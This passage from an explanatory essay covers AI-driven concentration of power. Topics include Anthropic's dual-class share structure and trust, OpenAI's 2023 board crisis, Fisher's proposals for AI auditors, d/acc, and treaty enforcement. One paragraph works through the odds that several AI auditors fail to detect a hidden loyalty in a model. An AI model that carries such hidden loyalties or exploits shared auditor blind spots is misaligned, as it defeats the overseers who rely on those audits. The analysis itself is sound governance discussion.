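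A common limit can reduce the conflict between these aims. If a rule caps spending at 10 for each of the five rivals, they spend 50 in total, the same as two rivals with no limit. Regulators could keep AI companies separate while making all of them meet the same safety standard. If the companies set the standard themselves, their agreement might be hard to tell from a cartel, as with the Chinese polysilicon producers.

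Carvalho expects AI companies to resist such policies with lobbying, lawyers and influence over how officials think. He says citizens may have to rely on one part of the elite opposing another. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils and many countries still choose juries. A lottery prevents people from buying those seats, but lobbyists can still approach the members once they are chosen, and inexperienced members may depend heavily on advisers.

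Third, he proposes that democracies outside the United States develop their own AI systems so that American companies can't extort them. This would make capture by one country harder, but it would also add entrants to the AI race. It might provide less independence than it seems to, because several of the national projects he lists run on chips from one American company, Nvidia.

### Who can overrule Anthropic?

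Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026, with rules that stop its new shareholders from pushing it toward faster growth. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide. Buyers of ordinary shares split the other 49.9%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds another single share that lets them choose four of the seven directors.

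The founders' votes are far out of proportion to what they own. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, and by Lichtenberg's figures Anthropic has roughly 17 billion, so together they own about 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of that, which would leave them with 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that their modest stakes would have given them little say without such an arrangement.

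Two rules limit the founders' control. If most of them can't agree, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The share also disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the arrangement for 90 days.

This structure may protect slack from investors, but it doesn't protect it from rival developers. In February, months before it had any public shareholders, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. The structure also requires the public to trust a few people to use the slack well. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or make the trust less independent. Frazier also saw nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management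 to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

Older criticisms concern whether investors could end the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that stockholders could apparently overrule or change it, and criticized the secrecy of the details. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Anthropic has since published more, and Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now requires substantial agreement from several parties. Nobody has yet seen the trust's directors block something the founders wanted.

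OpenAI faced such a test in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, a committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can now halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, which gives them a reason to consider profits.

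### When nobody can refuse an order

OpenAI's employees could overturn the board's decision because the company couldn't run without them. In *Liberty by Design* (2025), Jordan Fisher argues that people's ability to refuse and resign is one of the main checks on power, although much of it appears in no constitution. Officials can leak, for example, and talented people can avoid employers they despise. The most capable people often refuse to serve even a dictator, which leaves him with loyal but less competent followers.

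One of Fisher's examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. Fisher says Petrov refused to launch nuclear weapons, but his job was actually to report the warning, and he reported it as a false alarm. An AI system that followed its instructions exactly might have passed the warning on.

If AI replaces these people, fewer checks remain the more obedient it is to whoever is in charge. Fisher therefore wants the AI systems that governments use to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers must. This would make it harder for a leader to use their office to gain absolute power. The safeguard would fail if the leader could retrain the system or appoint the judges who interpret the constitution.

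Fisher also proposes that Congress get AI as capable as the president's, with as much computing power and access to everything the president's systems do. If Congress found abuses, it could quickly stop paying for the president's computers. Congress already relies on inspectors general, who are independent officials inside government agencies. But the president can dismiss them, and President Trump dismissed about 17 at once in January 2025. AI inspectors that answered to Congress would be harder to dismiss. However, a majority loyal to the president might not want to know what they found, and a president who controlled the data centres might keep them running without Congress's money.

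Fisher would check the inspectors by having AI systems from several companies audit one another and then forget any trade secrets they saw. Suppose each of three auditors misses a hidden loyalty 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 1 of 1,000 cases. But if half of each auditor's misses come from a weakness that all three share, they all miss it in at least 1 of 20. The auditors therefore need different weaknesses, which is difficult if companies train their models on similar data. Fisher thinks the first trusted auditor has to exist before AI takes over building AI, while people who could blow the whistle are still involved.

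Fisher would also guarantee every citizen an amount of computing power that they can use but never sell. The ban on selling would prevent a repeat of what happened to Russia's vouchers. But the guarantee would depend on a government or company continuing to run the machines, and Fisher admits it would take an enormous amount of energy.

### Keeping people safe and useful

Drago and Laine doubt that better institutions can last if powerful people have no material reason to respect them. They propose averting catastrophes, diffusing AI widely and democratising institutions.

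Drago and Laine want to avert catastrophes partly because governments often seize new powers after a disaster and keep them. If AI helped someone release an engineered virus, voters might accept a state monopoly on AI that they would reject today. To make such an attack less likely to succeed, Drago and Laine propose screening DNA orders, monitoring sewage for new germs and disinfecting indoor air. They also suggest using AI to rewrite old software and prove mathematically that it is secure, which AI has begun to do.

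This follows a programme that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, set out in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He called it d/acc, for "defensive accelerationism", and the d also stands for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect things than to attack them, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology.

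The mathematics of contests shows why an advantage for defenders would preserve slack. Suppose two neighbours each own something worth 100 and each tries to take the other's. If attack and defence are equally easy, each can expect to end up with 50 after subtracting what they spend on fighting. If defenders win 90% of evenly funded fights, each can expect to end up with 82, because both spend less on fighting when attacks are less likely to succeed.

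Defence can also entrench whoever is in power, since a tyrant may use the same defences against a rebellion. Some defensive tools, such as tracking who buys dangerous materials, also help a government watch its citizens. Defence helps only where the technology allows it, so a cheap new weapon with no countermeasure would revive the demand for central control.

Drago and Laine propose diffusing AI by building tools that make people more productive and keep them in charge for as long as possible. Firms and states would then still need people and have a reason to invest in them. In the meantime, many people could acquire businesses, data and AI systems of their own. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

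In April 2025 they expected people to remain essential for at least a few years. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores since then suggests that people may have less time. A technology can also spread to millions of users while its ownership becomes more concentrated. One of their examples of a tool that kept the user in control was Cursor, a fast-growing coding product from a startup. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, has since bought it, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (December 2026).

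Diffusion also protects people only if a cheap AI system can compete with an expensive one, and Drago and Laine know of no general argument that it can. For example, a company might spend ten times as much on AI as the residents who are suing it.

| If the chance of winning depends on | Company wins |
|---|---|
| The square root of spending | 76% |
| Spending | 91% |
| The square of spending | 99% |

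Giving everyone a modest AI system greatly limits the company's power in the first case but barely limits it in the last.

Proposals for democratising institutions include campaign finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and AI that tracks which companies lobbied for a bill. Another is a system that could give a politician as detailed a picture of voters' views as a year of travelling among them. These measures would make it harder to turn money into influence, but they need the consent of politicians who may benefit from the present rules. Such detailed knowledge of voters could also help a politician manipulate them.

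Kulveit and colleagues start with measurement, because a society can't respond to a loss of influence that it hasn't noticed. They propose tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with how many major company decisions AI makes and how complicated laws become. Measurement would make gradual capture harder to hide, though it wouldn't stop it on its own.

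They would also require that humans make critical decisions and tax AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more people gain by evading it. If human oversight costs a firm $1 million a year and the fine for skipping it is $10 million, the firm saves money by cheating unless inspectors catch it at least one year in ten. A country that enforces the limits strictly may also fall behind countries that don't.

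Their longer-term ideas include AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. They warn that giving people more direct control over the state may not be enough, since AI could also shape what people want. They want research on how to keep a whole system of people and machines serving human interests, and say that nobody yet has a convincing plan.

### One authority or several

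The most far-reaching proposal is to end the competition by establishing a single authority that can settle all major conflicts and stop all rivals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. It could be a democratic world government, a dictator, a dominant AI system or even a moral code strong enough to enforce itself. Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* ends with a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI system that shares human values and protects them from competition everywhere. Under such an authority, nobody would have to give up slack to keep up with rivals, but the authority could take all of that slack itself.

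Drago and Laine object that people who gather power for a temporary purpose seldom give it back. Lenin expected the workers' state to wither away, but it gave Stalin the means to rule by terror. Drago and Laine also attack Bostrom's description of a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck and AI watches for anyone building a weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom was considering what might be necessary if almost anyone could destroy a city, but a government could also use that system to find every dissident.

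Carlsmith takes the case for control more seriously, because the locusts he imagines would never agree to hold back. But he compares preventing every future rival to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him. An authority would also have to control competition inside itself and keep its own aims from drifting, without stopping all learning and change. People who ask for more control also tend to imagine their favourite version of it, but they may get an incompetent or totalitarian one.

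The danger of a singleton depends heavily on whether people could remove a bad one. Suppose that each year a good government has a 1% chance of turning into a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 5% chance of ending. In the long run, a country lives under tyranny about 17% of the time. If a tyranny can never end, the chance of being under one reaches 63% after 100 years and keeps rising. Outsiders have ended some of the worst governments, but a world government would have no neighbours to overthrow it. Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge in 1979, and Tanzania's overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda the same year.

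Treaties and coalitions are meant to stop particular kinds of competition while leaving several powers in place. How well they have worked depends a good deal on whether members can detect and punish cheating.

| Agreement | What it limited | How members enforced it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships | Big ships are hard to hide | Navies built more cruisers, and Japan left in 1936 |
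| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet medium-range missiles | Inspections on each other's territory | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, but the US left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Gases that damage the ozone layer | Limits on trade with non-members | Every country joined, and production fell by about 99% |

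These cases differ in many ways besides enforcement. Replacing the gases was fairly cheap, for example, and the Soviet Union was short of money when it gave up its missiles. The cases still suggest that a treaty can work without a world government, although the naval and missile treaties lasted only as long as the main powers wanted them to.

Trade penalties can solve the problem of the outsider who profits from everyone else's restraint. In the contest for 100, a third side that stayed outside the limit could expect to keep 31. If it joined and spent 10 like the others, it would keep about 23. Joining would therefore be the better choice if the coalition could penalize outsiders by more than 8. For AI, the penalty could be losing access to advanced chips, since only a few companies can make them and the machines that produce them. The penalty would weaken if the outsider learned to make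 its own chips.

A treaty on AI would also need inspections that don't reveal military or commercial secrets. Drago and Laine suggest AI inspectors that check for violations and report nothing else, though each side would first have to trust them. Counting chips and measuring data centres' electricity use may be easier, but these measurements become less informative if developers find ways to train dangerous systems with less computing power.

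An agreement among powers can become a singleton in Bostrom's sense if its members can jointly settle every major conflict. Such an agreement is safer if it covers only a few dangers and no member controls all of the courts, inspectors and weapons. The coalition could still use force against an actor that refuses all limits, but only if several governments agreed. This requirement makes abuse harder but also slows the coalition's response to a fast-growing rival.
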